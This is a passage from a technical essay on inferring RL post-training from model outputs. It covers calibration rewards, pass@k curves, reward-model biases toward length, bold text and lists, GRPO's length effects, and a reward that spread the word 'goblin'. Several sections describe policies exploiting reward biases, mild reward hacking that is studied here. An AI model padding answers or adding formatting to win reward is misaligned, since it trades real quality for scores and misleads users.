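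The direction of the error is partial evidence of reward training, which tends to produce overconfidence, whereas these base models were underconfident. However, post-trained models using chain-of-thought were also underconfident on GSM8K, although they were overconfident on the harder mathematics set. The theory does not predict what happens in models that always reason before answering. Miscalibration is therefore most informative for short, direct answers to factual questions, sampled at a known temperature.

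### Rewards that improve calibration

RL can also reduce overconfidence if the reward takes confidence into account. Leng and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. In the first, PPO-M, they trained the reward model further, so that it preferred high confidence after the better answer of a pair and low confidence after the worse one. In the second, PPO-C, they left the reward model alone and adjusted its score:

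r = r̂ + 2 · (r̂ − r̄) · (s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, r̄ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If the model states 90 per cent confidence, an answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8, and an answer one point below average loses 0.8. If the model states 10 per cent confidence, the answer one point below average gains 0.8 instead.

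The next table shows results for Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA with direct answers. AUC is the chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 means confidence carries no information about correctness.

| Training | ECE | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.21 | 0.59 | 72% |
| SFT, then ordinary PPO | 0.17 | 0.58 | 76% |
| SFT, then PPO-M | 0.12 | 0.56 | 77% |
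| SFT, then PPO-C | 0.05 | 0.58 | 77% |

Both methods left the model better calibrated than the SFT model it started from, so good calibration cannot rule out RL. The model's stated confidence moved closer to its overall accuracy, but the AUC did not improve, meaning that confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

PPO-C does not reward accurate probabilities as such. Its adjustment is a straight line in s, so the reward is highest at 0 or 100 per cent confidence, depending on whether the model's answer is likely to score below or above average. A proper scoring rule would avoid this. Suppose a model has a chance q of being right and earns 1 for a correct answer, minus the squared error of its stated confidence. The expected reward is

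q² − (s − q)²,

which is highest when s equals q. With q = 0.7, stating 70 per cent earns 0.49 on average and stating 100 per cent earns 0.40. Because q² rises with q, the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The honesty that cross-entropy encourages is therefore a property of proper scoring rules in general, and a developer can build it into a reward.

This reward would calibrate only the confidence that the model states. It would still favour giving the most likely answer every time, so a model could learn to state 70 per cent confidence while giving the same answer in all 50 samples. Its verbalised confidence would be accurate, but its semantic confidence would be far too high.

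## Success over many attempts: pass@k curves

If RL narrows a model's outputs, it should raise the success rate on the first attempt but leave less to gain from later ones. With enough attempts, the base model might overtake the RL model. Several studies have found this. Anyone with checkable problems and access to both models can test for it using only the text the models generate.

### Definition and an example

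Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Researchers average this over all the problems in a benchmark. They do not know p, and putting the observed success rate into the formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. Instead, they sample n answers, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones and calculate

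1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. If two of ten answers are correct, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no correct answer, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78 per cent. Using the observed rate of 20 per cent in the first formula would give 67 per cent. The estimator is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions equals the true value.

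In an invented benchmark of ten problems, the base model solves each problem in 5 per cent of its attempts. After RL, it solves six of them in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the other four.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | RL model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 5 | 23% | 60% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 18 | 60.3% | 60.0% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

The curves cross at about k = 18. The RL model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but extra attempts barely help it.

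If RL had instead left the four lost problems with a success rate of one in a thousand, the curves would cross at almost the same point, but the RL model would reach 85 per cent at k = 1,000 and approach 100 per cent after that. In practice, a problem that a model "cannot solve" is usually one that it did not solve in the number of attempts the researchers could run.

### Base models that overtake their RL versions

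The best-known evidence comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared base models (Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters) with versions of the same models trained with RL but no SFT. The six benchmarks ranged from the school problems of GSM8K to the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024. The largest k was 128 on some benchmarks and 1,024 on others. They sampled all models at temperature 0.6, using the same prompts and no worked examples.

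The RL models were ahead on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, two other RL models started with leads of up to nearly 30 points but fell behind as k grew. The same pattern appeared in programming and in mathematics with images. The RL models there had been trained from instruction-tuned models, so they were compared with those models instead of base models.

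On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all among those 23. In a range of about fifty programming problems, the RL model failed four that the starting model had solved and solved one that the starting model had not. The base model also assigned high probability to the RL model's answers, although Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems. They concluded that RL makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it already had, but does not give it new ones.

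Distillation had a different effect. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B after SFT on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Its curve stayed well above the base model's at every k tested, presumably because the teacher's text contained solutions that the base model would rarely find. DeepSeek-R1 had itself been through RL, so a model can inherit the effects of a reward without its curve crossing the base model's.

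Yue and colleagues say that base models consistently score higher than RL-trained models at large k, but the results of their more controlled runs are less clear. In those runs, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 Omni-MATH problems and tested it on 821 others and on MATH500.

| Model | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
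| RL, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| RL, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| RL, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps, pass@1 on Omni-MATH had more than doubled, while pass@256 had fallen by less than a percentage point, or about seven problems. At k = 256, three of the six RL algorithms tested scored slightly above the base model on Omni-MATH, and all six did on MATH500. The clear loss at large k came with longer training. A weak KL penalty, with a weight of 0.001, did not prevent this loss. It left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

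### Curves that do not cross

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained Qwen2.5 base models with reinforcement learning (RL) on 92,000 problems from six fields, including mathematics, programming and logic. On AIME 2024, the pass@k curves of the 7B base and RL models crossed at k = 64. The 32B RL model stayed ahead of its base model throughout the range tested.

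On Zebra Puzzles, which ask who lives in which house given a list of clues, RL raised pass@k at every k tested for both the 7B and 32B models. The 7B model's curve levelled off at around k = 32, while the 32B model's was still rising at the largest k. Three other RL models built on the same 7B base but not trained on such puzzles averaged at most 1 out of 100, compared with 39 for the model that was. Cheng and colleagues suggest that RL mostly brings out existing skills in mathematics, which is common in pretraining data, and is more likely to teach new skills in areas where the base model has seen few examples.

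*Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (Yin, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a study of gene-editing questions, also found a difference by size, with the curves crossing for a 1.5B model but not for a 7B one. Size cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Yue and colleagues saw a 32B RL model overtaken on AIME 2024. The studies also differ in training data, sampling settings and the largest k they tried.

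### Problems gained and lost in the same run

A model's average score can fall even when it learns to solve some new problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, used RL to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 mathematics problems and tracked its results on three other benchmarks. The base model had failed 265 of the benchmark problems in all 256 attempts and had solved the other 711 at least once. By the end of training, the model could solve 38 of the 265 but could no longer solve 152 of the 711.

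Chance explains some of these changes, because a model with a very low success rate on a problem may solve it in one set of 256 attempts and fail in the next. If training had changed nothing, gains and losses would be about equally common, so the overall loss is real. The gains are less certain, because 21 of the 38 rest on a single correct answer and only three rest on five or more. If a model's success rate had not changed and it had produced five correct answers in total, all five would fall in the later set about 3 per cent of the time, so chance could produce a few such cases among hundreds of problems.

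Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to training on problems the model can already solve. The model writes eight answers to each training problem. If one in eight attempts succeeds, pass@256 is already almost exactly 100 per cent and can barely rise. Training on the problem still makes the model favour its most common correct answers, and it then gives less varied answers to other problems too. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, average pass@1 on the two larger benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

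To test the explanation, they updated the model only on problems where all eight answers were wrong. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Updating only on problems with higher success rates tended to reduce pass@256, and the reduction grew with the success rate. A group of eight wrong answers contains no correct answer to reinforce, so this training works only by making the sampled mistakes less likely. Ordinary GRPO provides no learning signal for such a group, because every answer's reward equals the group average.

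This experiment shows that RL can raise pass@256. It is weaker evidence that RL taught the model to solve problems it could not solve before, since a model can often fail eight times in a row on a problem it is able to solve. If it succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts, it will fail all eight 66 per cent of the time, yet its pass@256 on that problem is almost 100 per cent. The team also ran each method only once, on one 7B model.

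*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise attributes the shrinkage to problems that the base model solves only occasionally, and recommends that researchers report how many of these a trained model no longer solves. Repeated attempts are also most useful on these problems.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, propose that RL first shrinks and later expands the set of problems a model can solve. In their explanation, training reinforces common options more often, which is also why the probabilities of equally good answers diverge. Suppose a model chooses among three reasoning steps. It takes the first half the time, and that step leads to the right answer in 60 per cent of cases. The second always works, but the model takes it only 1 per cent of the time. The model takes the third the remaining 49 per cent of the time, and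 it never works.

The average reward is 0.31. The common step has an advantage of 0.29 and the rare one 0.69, but the common step gets far more reinforcement because the model samples it fifty times as often. Once the useless step is gone, the model might take the common step 99 per cent of the time and the rare one 1 per cent. The average reward is then 0.604, so the common step's advantage is slightly negative and the rare step's is nearly 0.4. From then on, training shifts probability towards the better step.

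The second stage occurs only if the rare option earns more reward than the common one. If both always lead to a correct answer, neither can have a negative advantage, and the common option stays more likely. The theory could therefore explain how a model finds more reliable reasoning steps, but it does not predict that RL will restore a variety of equally correct solutions.

The experiments give the second stage only limited support. When Yao and colleagues trained a Qwen model, the variety of next-token choices recovered under modified algorithms but collapsed under plain GRPO. They cite Liu and colleagues, who argue that most studies stop training after a few hundred steps, too early for new strategies to appear. Chen and colleagues trained for 140 steps and Yue and colleagues for 450, so the criticism applies to both, although pass@256 was still falling in both cases when training ended.

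Small benchmarks make such disagreements harder to settle. Two studies, by Yao and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested it on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. In both, the RL model solved 14 problems when given 256 attempts at each. The base model solved 14 in one study and 16 in the other, so whether RL appeared to have done harm depended on two problems. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) examines when crossings between pass@k curves are statistically reliable. It concludes that they reflect how training redistributes success across problems and do not show that the base model sets an absolute limit.

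### Lucky guesses and reliable solutions

At large k, a model can score well by guessing. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested models on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. The starting model solved every problem with 8,192 attempts. Someone guessing at random from the 30 values on each attempt would solve about 97 per cent of the problems within 100 attempts.

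Multiple-choice tests have the same weakness. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, Yao and colleagues found that pass@256 was 100 per cent for the base model and 91 per cent for the GRPO model. Random guessing would also score almost exactly 100 per cent. The GRPO model scored lower because it never chose the right option on some questions, which is a sign of low variety but little evidence about reasoning.

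Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems and the RL model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had at least one valid solution to five of six and the RL model to four of six.

These checks are small, and at least one judgement looks too generous. A base-model solution that the paper prints as correct adds four numbers to get 1,924 when the total is 2,024, and later gets 805 when the sum is 905. The two errors cancel out, so the final answer of 73 is right. The programming results are stronger evidence against the objection, because a guessed program almost never passes all its tests and the curves crossed there too.

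Dragoi and colleagues propose measuring reliability directly. Cover@τ is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. In the invented case above, the base model's Cover@0.05 is 100 per cent and its Cover@0.2 is zero, while the RL model scores 60 per cent at every threshold up to 0.9. The two measures are related by

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ,

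so pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. At k = 1 every threshold has the same weight. At k = 100, thresholds below 3 per cent have 95 per cent of the weight, so the score depends almost entirely on problems that the model solves at least occasionally.

A pass@k curve can hide differences in reliability. Suppose model A solves every problem half the time, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50 per cent, and A is ahead at every larger k. Cover@τ, the share of problems a model solves with probability at least τ, is higher for A when τ is 0.5 or less and higher for B when τ is above 0.5. If two models' Cover@τ curves cross once, their pass@k curves cross at most once. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) derives a general bound on the number of crossings between the pass@k curves of base and RL models.

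Dragoi and colleagues found that, on harder versions of five mathematics tasks, the starting model solved 15 per cent of problems at a threshold of 0.2 and 1 per cent at 0.8. After GRPO, it solved 23 per cent and 12 per cent. The RL model was ahead even at the lower threshold, where pass@k at large k might have suggested that the starting model would lead.

Cover@τ cannot distinguish guesses from rare but valid solutions. A model that finds a correct proof once in a hundred attempts scores zero at a threshold of 0.2, although the proof would be valuable to anyone who could check it with a program. Dragoi and colleagues mention another measure, CoT-Pass@k, which requires both the reasoning and the final answer to be correct. It addresses the problem more directly, but a person or a program has to judge the reasoning.

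### Crossing curves as evidence of RL

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, found that SFT can also raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k, which weakens a crossing as evidence of RL. This happens because the model's answers converge on a single line of reasoning. Averaging the weights of an early and a late SFT checkpoint improved both scores, so the late checkpoint's higher pass@1 did not require its lower pass@k. Changing the temperature or stopping training early improved one score only by worsening the other.

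SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, by contrast, raised the whole curve. The direction of the change therefore depends on the examples, the length of training and the starting model. The curves may or may not cross after either RL or SFT, so whether they cross doesn't show which method was used.

Sampling settings can move or remove a crossing. At a temperature of zero, a model gives essentially the same answer every time, so its curve is flat. If both models use that setting, the RL model keeps its first-attempt lead at every k. Cheng and colleagues found that raising the temperature improved their RL models at large k, as did raising top-p. Top-p limits sampling to the most likely tokens. At their standard setting of 0.7, a model choosing among four tokens with probabilities of 60, 25, 10 and 5 per cent can produce only the first two.

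Differences in randomness do not explain every crossing of the pass@k curves. Yue and colleagues raised an RL model's temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's. The RL model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's at large k.

Pass@k curves also depend on the scoring rule, because base models often put the right answer in the wrong place. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box, instead of requiring one particular position, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark. A stricter rule can therefore exaggerate the benefit of RL on the first attempt and move the crossing of the base and RL curves to a larger k.

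If a benchmark is too easy, all the curves approach 100 per cent and differ little. In Chen and colleagues' study, a simple RL algorithm reduced pass@256 by 4.2 points on MATH-500 and 9.8 points on OlympiadBench, where the base model scored 96.2 and 78.5 per cent respectively. On very hard problems, any crossing may appear only after more attempts.

Most importantly, the comparison requires the matching base model to produce the second curve. A different developer's base model is a poor substitute because its pretraining data may have included more or less mathematics. Even with the matching base model, the comparison cannot separate the effects of RL from those of the rest of a finished assistant's post-training. Yue and colleagues could attribute the changes in their mathematics models to RL because those models had no other post-training.

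### What a single curve can show

A single curve still gives some information about how a model's success rate varies between problems. Suppose a model has a pass@1 of 54 per cent. If it had a 54 per cent chance of solving each problem on every attempt, its pass@5 would be 98 per cent. If its pass@5 is only 60 per cent, as in the invented case, it must solve some problems almost every time and others almost never.

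RL tends to split problems into those a model nearly always solves and those it never solves. On Minerva, Yue and colleagues found that RL increased the number of both kinds for a 7B model and reduced the number it solved around 10 or 20 per cent of the time. An outsider can see this split without the base model by counting the correct answers to each problem. This also identifies the problems in each group.

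However, a flat curve has several other possible causes. A low temperature produces one without any post-training, and SFT can make answers converge. If a benchmark mixes very easy problems with nearly impossible ones, almost any model will solve the easy ones and fail the rest, even with many attempts. Controlling the temperature and choosing problems of intermediate difficulty can reduce these doubts, but doesn't distinguish SFT from RL. A steep curve does not rule out RL either, since Cheng and colleagues' 32B model was still solving more Zebra Puzzles at the largest k they tried.

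## Length, formatting and favoured words

Low variety shows that a model concentrates on a few kinds of answer, but not why it produces those kinds. Length, formatting and word choice can shift in a particular direction, such as towards longer answers, so they might reveal what a reward favoured. A model that always writes 100 words and one that always writes 400 have equally uniform lengths but different averages. The average can also change while variety stays the same, for example if answers that used to range from 50 to 250 words now range from 300 to 500.

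By the odds rule, adding a bonus to every answer with a certain feature makes the feature more common at the optimum, and adding a penalty makes it rarer. Inferring a bonus from a feature's spread is riskier, because a feature can also spread without one. Suppose a model uses some phrase in 10 per cent of its answers, and those answers are right 90 per cent of the time, while the rest are right 30 per cent of the time. A model that kept only its correct answers would use the phrase 25 per cent of the time, although nobody rewarded the phrase. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes experiments on such side effects, using arithmetic questions and a reward for correctness alone.

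### Longer answers after RLHF

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), the founding study of length, Singhal, Xu and colleagues applied PPO to SFT models built on Llama 7B, using three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to open questions. Stack contains technical answers from StackExchange, ranked by upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers in each pair, under prompts designed to make one better than the other.

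PPO made answers longer in all three settings. To find out how much of the rise in reward came from length, the team sorted answers into groups 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after PPO within each group. They then replaced the learned reward model with a formula that ignored everything except length:

r = 1 − | length/L − 1 |,

where L is a target length. With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, an answer of 156 tokens scores 1 and an answer of 78 or 234 tokens scores 0.5. As a further comparison, they sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. Win rates in the table are against ordinary SFT answers, as judged by language models that simulate human raters.

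| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, SFT | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens, ordinary PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of PPO's reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Average tokens, length-only reward | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Average tokens, longest of eight | 141 | 249 | 117 |
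| Win rate, longest of eight | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain came from longer answers. The exact share is uncertain because PPO lengthened the answers so much that few were as short as the SFT model's. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, 15 per cent of the gain was not due to length. On Stack, the SFT answers were already close to the maximum length, so lengthening them could add less reward.

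The length-only reward matched ordinary PPO's win rates, and the judges' preference for long answers only partly explains this. On WebGPT, its answers were shorter than the longest-of-eight answers but won more often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the model has to become more descriptive to reach the target length. When they removed the penalty, answers on WebGPT and RLCD grew longer and the win rates fell to 53 and 51 per cent.

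The raters had only a mild preference for length. In WebGPT, they preferred the longer answer in 55.7 per cent of pairs. At the study's KL weight of 0.04, RL on a reward model that captured only this preference would still multiply the longer answer's odds by about 300 at the optimum. Even before RL began, the actual reward model favoured length more strongly than the raters did. Across sets of eight answers to the same question, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. The team found that reward models learned little from most pairs, and that their most confident predictions, including the wrong ones, favoured the longer answer.

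Stronger KL penalties, rescaled rewards and explicit length penalties reduced the growth in length or made training fail, but none brought answers back to the SFT model's length. But when the team balanced the Stack preference data so that preferred answers were no longer usually the longer ones, PPO produced answers of 148 tokens, compared with the SFT model's 203. These answers beat ordinary PPO's in 57 per cent of comparisons. The same balancing left the WebGPT reward model's accuracy close to chance and barely reduced the RLCD model's preference for longer answers.

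### Lists, bold text and emojis

Models can exploit formatting in the same way, since adding a list is easier than improving an argument. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared preferred and rejected answers in large preference datasets. In about 50,000 conversations judged by users of a public chatbot ranking, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. When GPT-4 judged answers for the AlpacaEval benchmark, the ones it preferred averaged 325 words and the ones it rejected 239. The human users and GPT-4 both tended to choose answers with bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, but only GPT-4 favoured emojis and links.

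Formatted answers may also have better content, so these figures do not show that the formatting itself won votes. To isolate the effect of formatting, Zhang and colleagues removed one feature at a time from formatted answers and asked model judges to compare the two versions, with 200 pairs for each feature. A judge with no preference would choose the formatted version half the time.

| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
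|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 76% | 87% | 87% |
| FsfairX, a reward model | 96% | 69% | 15% | 65% |
| ArmoRM, a reward model that scores several qualities | 98% | 51% | 55% | 27% |
| Zephyr, a DPO model | 38% | 50% | 27% | 58% |

This test was not run on people, so the evidence about human taste is weaker than the evidence about models. Zephyr's entry uses the log-ratio between the model and its base as the reward. Zephyr's training made answers with bold text or emojis less likely relative to the same answers without them.

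A reward model can acquire such a preference from very little data. The team removed every formatted answer from a preference dataset of up to 71,600 pairs, then added a few pairs in which only the preferred answer used bold text or a list. Adding 0.7 per cent of bold-text pairs, at most about 500, raised the reward model's preference for bold text from 57.5 to 88 per cent. The same share of list pairs raised its preference for lists from 51 to 77.5 per cent. The effect might be smaller in ordinary data, where other formatted answers could contradict the added pairs.

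The language models trained against these rewards used more of the favoured formatting. When training started from a Llama 3 8B model that had only been through SFT, PPO and a repeated form of DPO amplified the bias more than ordinary DPO did. In each round, repeated DPO samples new answers from the latest model and uses the reward model to judge them. After one round on 20,000 prompts, it had produced about as much bias as ordinary DPO did on 60,000. This is good evidence that sampling and rewarding can strengthen a habit beyond its level in the SFT model, at least when the reward is known to be biased.

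By 2026, it was no longer clear that reward models favoured longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested an older reward model and four newer ones on school mathematics. Each problem had a wrong answer and a short and a long version of the right one, averaging 171 and 477 words. The older model chose the right answer much more often when it was long, but several of the newer ones chose it less often, so a concise wrong answer could score higher than a wordy correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers overcorrecting when they curated training data to remove the old preference for length.

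On a set of general prompts, the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt had an average absolute value of only 0.10 across the five reward models. This is only roughly comparable with the earlier 0.72, because the datasets differ from those of 2023. All five reward models also gave somewhat higher or lower scores to text typical of particular language models. In principle, RL could therefore move a model towards another model's style even without examples to copy, but the study did not test this by training language models.

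### Length when the reward is correctness

A reward for correct answers can also lengthen a model's output. Longer reasoning may solve more problems, in which case the reward favours length indirectly. The loss function can also affect length independently of the reward, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed for GRPO in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*.

GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the update by the number of tokens in the answer. If two wrong answers in the same group both have an advantage of −0.5, each token gets a weight of −0.0025 in a 200-token answer and −0.0005 in a 1,000-token one. Training therefore pushes the model away from short wrong answers more strongly than from long ones. Short correct answers are also reinforced more per token than long ones. As a result, a model tends to write more when it is mostly wrong and less when it is mostly right.

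The proposed correction, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead, and it does not divide by the spread of rewards within a group. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with both methods on mathematics problems, using a pass-or-fail reward. Answers grew longer under both as the reward rose, so some of the growth did not come from the flaw. Once the reward levelled off, answers kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On test problems, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's.

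GRPO's flaw, dividing by length, also appeared in all five open-source PPO implementations that Liu, Chen and colleagues checked, although PPO's published formula does not include it. Some earlier reports that reasoning lengthened as a model improved had relied on this code. Supervised methods can have the problem too. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that when a model is repeatedly fine-tuned on its own samples, training on both correct and incorrect answers produces longer outputs than training on correct answers alone.

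Later methods changed the effect but did not settle how to weight answers. One option is to average over all the tokens in a group, which weights every token equally. If four correct answers have 500 tokens each and four wrong ones have 1,000 each, the wrong answers supply two thirds of the tokens and dominate the update. Averaging within each answer first avoids this but gives a short answer as much weight as a long one. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) concludes that neither choice is fully satisfactory.

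A newer algorithm, GSPO, can shorten answers. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen vision-language model with GRPO and GSPO, changing only the loss. Answers became longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. Both algorithms ignore parts of the data when the model's probabilities have already moved too far in one step, but GSPO discards whole answers. With commonly used limits, it discards more wrong answers than right ones. Right answers then dominate the update, and dividing each answer's loss by its length favours the short ones. To correct this, the team multiplied each answer's loss by its length.

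Changing the training problems had a similar effect. Under GSPO, the same model's answers got shorter when it trained on one set of mostly illustrated science questions, and longer when the researchers added a set of harder mathematics problems. Someone who saw only the two finished models might infer that one was rewarded for short answers and the other for long ones, when the difference came from the problems.

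### How a reward spread goblins

Favoured words seem more promising than length as evidence of reinforcement learning, because few other causes would explain a model's overuse of a strange enough word. The best-documented case comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company began checking its verbal habits. A safety researcher had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" and asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

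The habit grew more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found it was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That setting accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as a response in the other settings.

An outsider could easily have attributed this pattern to the Nerdy system prompt rather than to a reward, because the prompt told the model to be playful and to acknowledge the strangeness of the world. OpenAI accepts that the prompt explained part of the effect. To look for another cause, the company compared answers the model had written during RL that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other answers to the same task. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature answers higher, and did so in 76.2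 per cent of the datasets examined, but the company does not say how much higher.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as creature words became more common in those samples during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from one setting to the other. It also found many examples mentioning goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, and an unusual number mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

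OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward favours playful answers, some of those answers contain the word, and later models learn from them through SFT. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. This is consistent with OpenAI's account but doesn't prove it, because GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and OpenAI does not say whether GPT-5.5's RL still used the faulty reward. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but it reports no experiment in which it retrained a model with only the reward removed.

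Even so, this is unusually direct evidence that a verbal habit came from a reward. Users noticed the goblins, but linking them to the reward required scored training samples and measurements from intermediate versions of the model, none of which users could see. Outsiders may also misjudge the habit because the company added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to keep GPT-5.5 from mentioning goblins.

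Detecting changes in the use of rare words also requires large samples. If a word appeared in one answer in 10,000, a rise of 175 per cent would bring it to 2.75 in 10,000. A tester with 10,000 answers from each model could easily miss the difference, while one with 100,000 would expect the word in about 10 answers before the rise and 27 or 28 after.

Researchers can deliberately produce the same habit through imitation. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) builds a fine-tuning set from 10,000 user messages in the Tülu 3 data. A small Qwen model answered them under a prompt that copied the opening of the Nerdy instructions and required a goblin in every answer. The researchers kept only the answers that included one. A model that imitated this set perfectly would include a goblin in every reply without any reward. Frequent mentions of goblins are therefore good evidence against training on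 ordinary human writing alone, but an outsider cannot tell from them whether a model was rewarded for the word or copied it.

### The same style without a reward

Length and lists are weaker evidence of RL than goblins because people like them too. In the Stack data, the longer of two answers had more upvotes in 59.6 per cent of pairs. Fine-tuning a model on the most popular answers would therefore teach it to write more than a typical contributor. Selecting answers in this way can increase length as much as RL does. In the RLCD setting, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 117 tokens, compared with 94 after PPO, and SFT on those longest answers would teach the model to write at similar length.

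SFT data written by a post-trained model also carries that model's style, including its response length and use of bold text. Training on such data can make responses longer or shorter. A second dataset in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* teaches brevity with 4,802 correct mathematics solutions that a model wrote when instructed to reason in fewer than 100 tokens.

Sometimes imitation training causes the excess length, and developers turn to RL to remove it. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a role-playing model trained only with SFT that was increasingly likely to write overlong replies as a conversation went on and sometimes broke the rules for marking actions. Its developers introduced RL to correct both faults. Anyone who treated long, badly formatted replies as a sign of RL would have misclassified the SFT-only model.

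Developers can also design the reward to make these signs of reinforcement learning less visible. In the RLCD setting, a length penalty reduced PPO's answers from 94 to 72 tokens, still above the SFT model's 59. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one to absorb the effect of formatting, and used only the quality output. Its preference for bold text fell from 89 to 50.5 per cent and its preference for lists from 92.5 to 53 per cent, with little or no loss of accuracy on most tests. Deleting every pair with such formatting removed 57 per cent of the data and made the reward model less accurate.

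Public rankings also influence style, because developers seeking a high place have a reason to train models to write what the judges like. When Zhang and colleagues ranked eight models with a reward model corrected for bold text and lists, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved up two places to first and Llama 3 70B dropped three to fifth. A ranking that controls for style in this way weakens the incentive to add formatting, so models tuned to do well on it may not format heavily, however much RL they have had.

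## Reasoning style and traits copied from a rewarded teacher

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and developers who reward them for correctness often score only the final answer. Such a reward puts no direct pressure on the wording of the reasoning, which could drift into a mixture of languages or into text that people can hardly read. SFT penalises every departure from the example text, including its reasoning, so this drift may be another way to tell RL from imitation.

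By the odds rule, though, a reward for correctness makes strange wording more common at the optimum only if that wording appears more often in correct answers than in incorrect ones. Any further drift must come from the training process.

### Mixed languages in reasoning

The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning and no supervised fine-tuning. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning was between the right tags (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, but the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the base model, which had learned from text in many languages.

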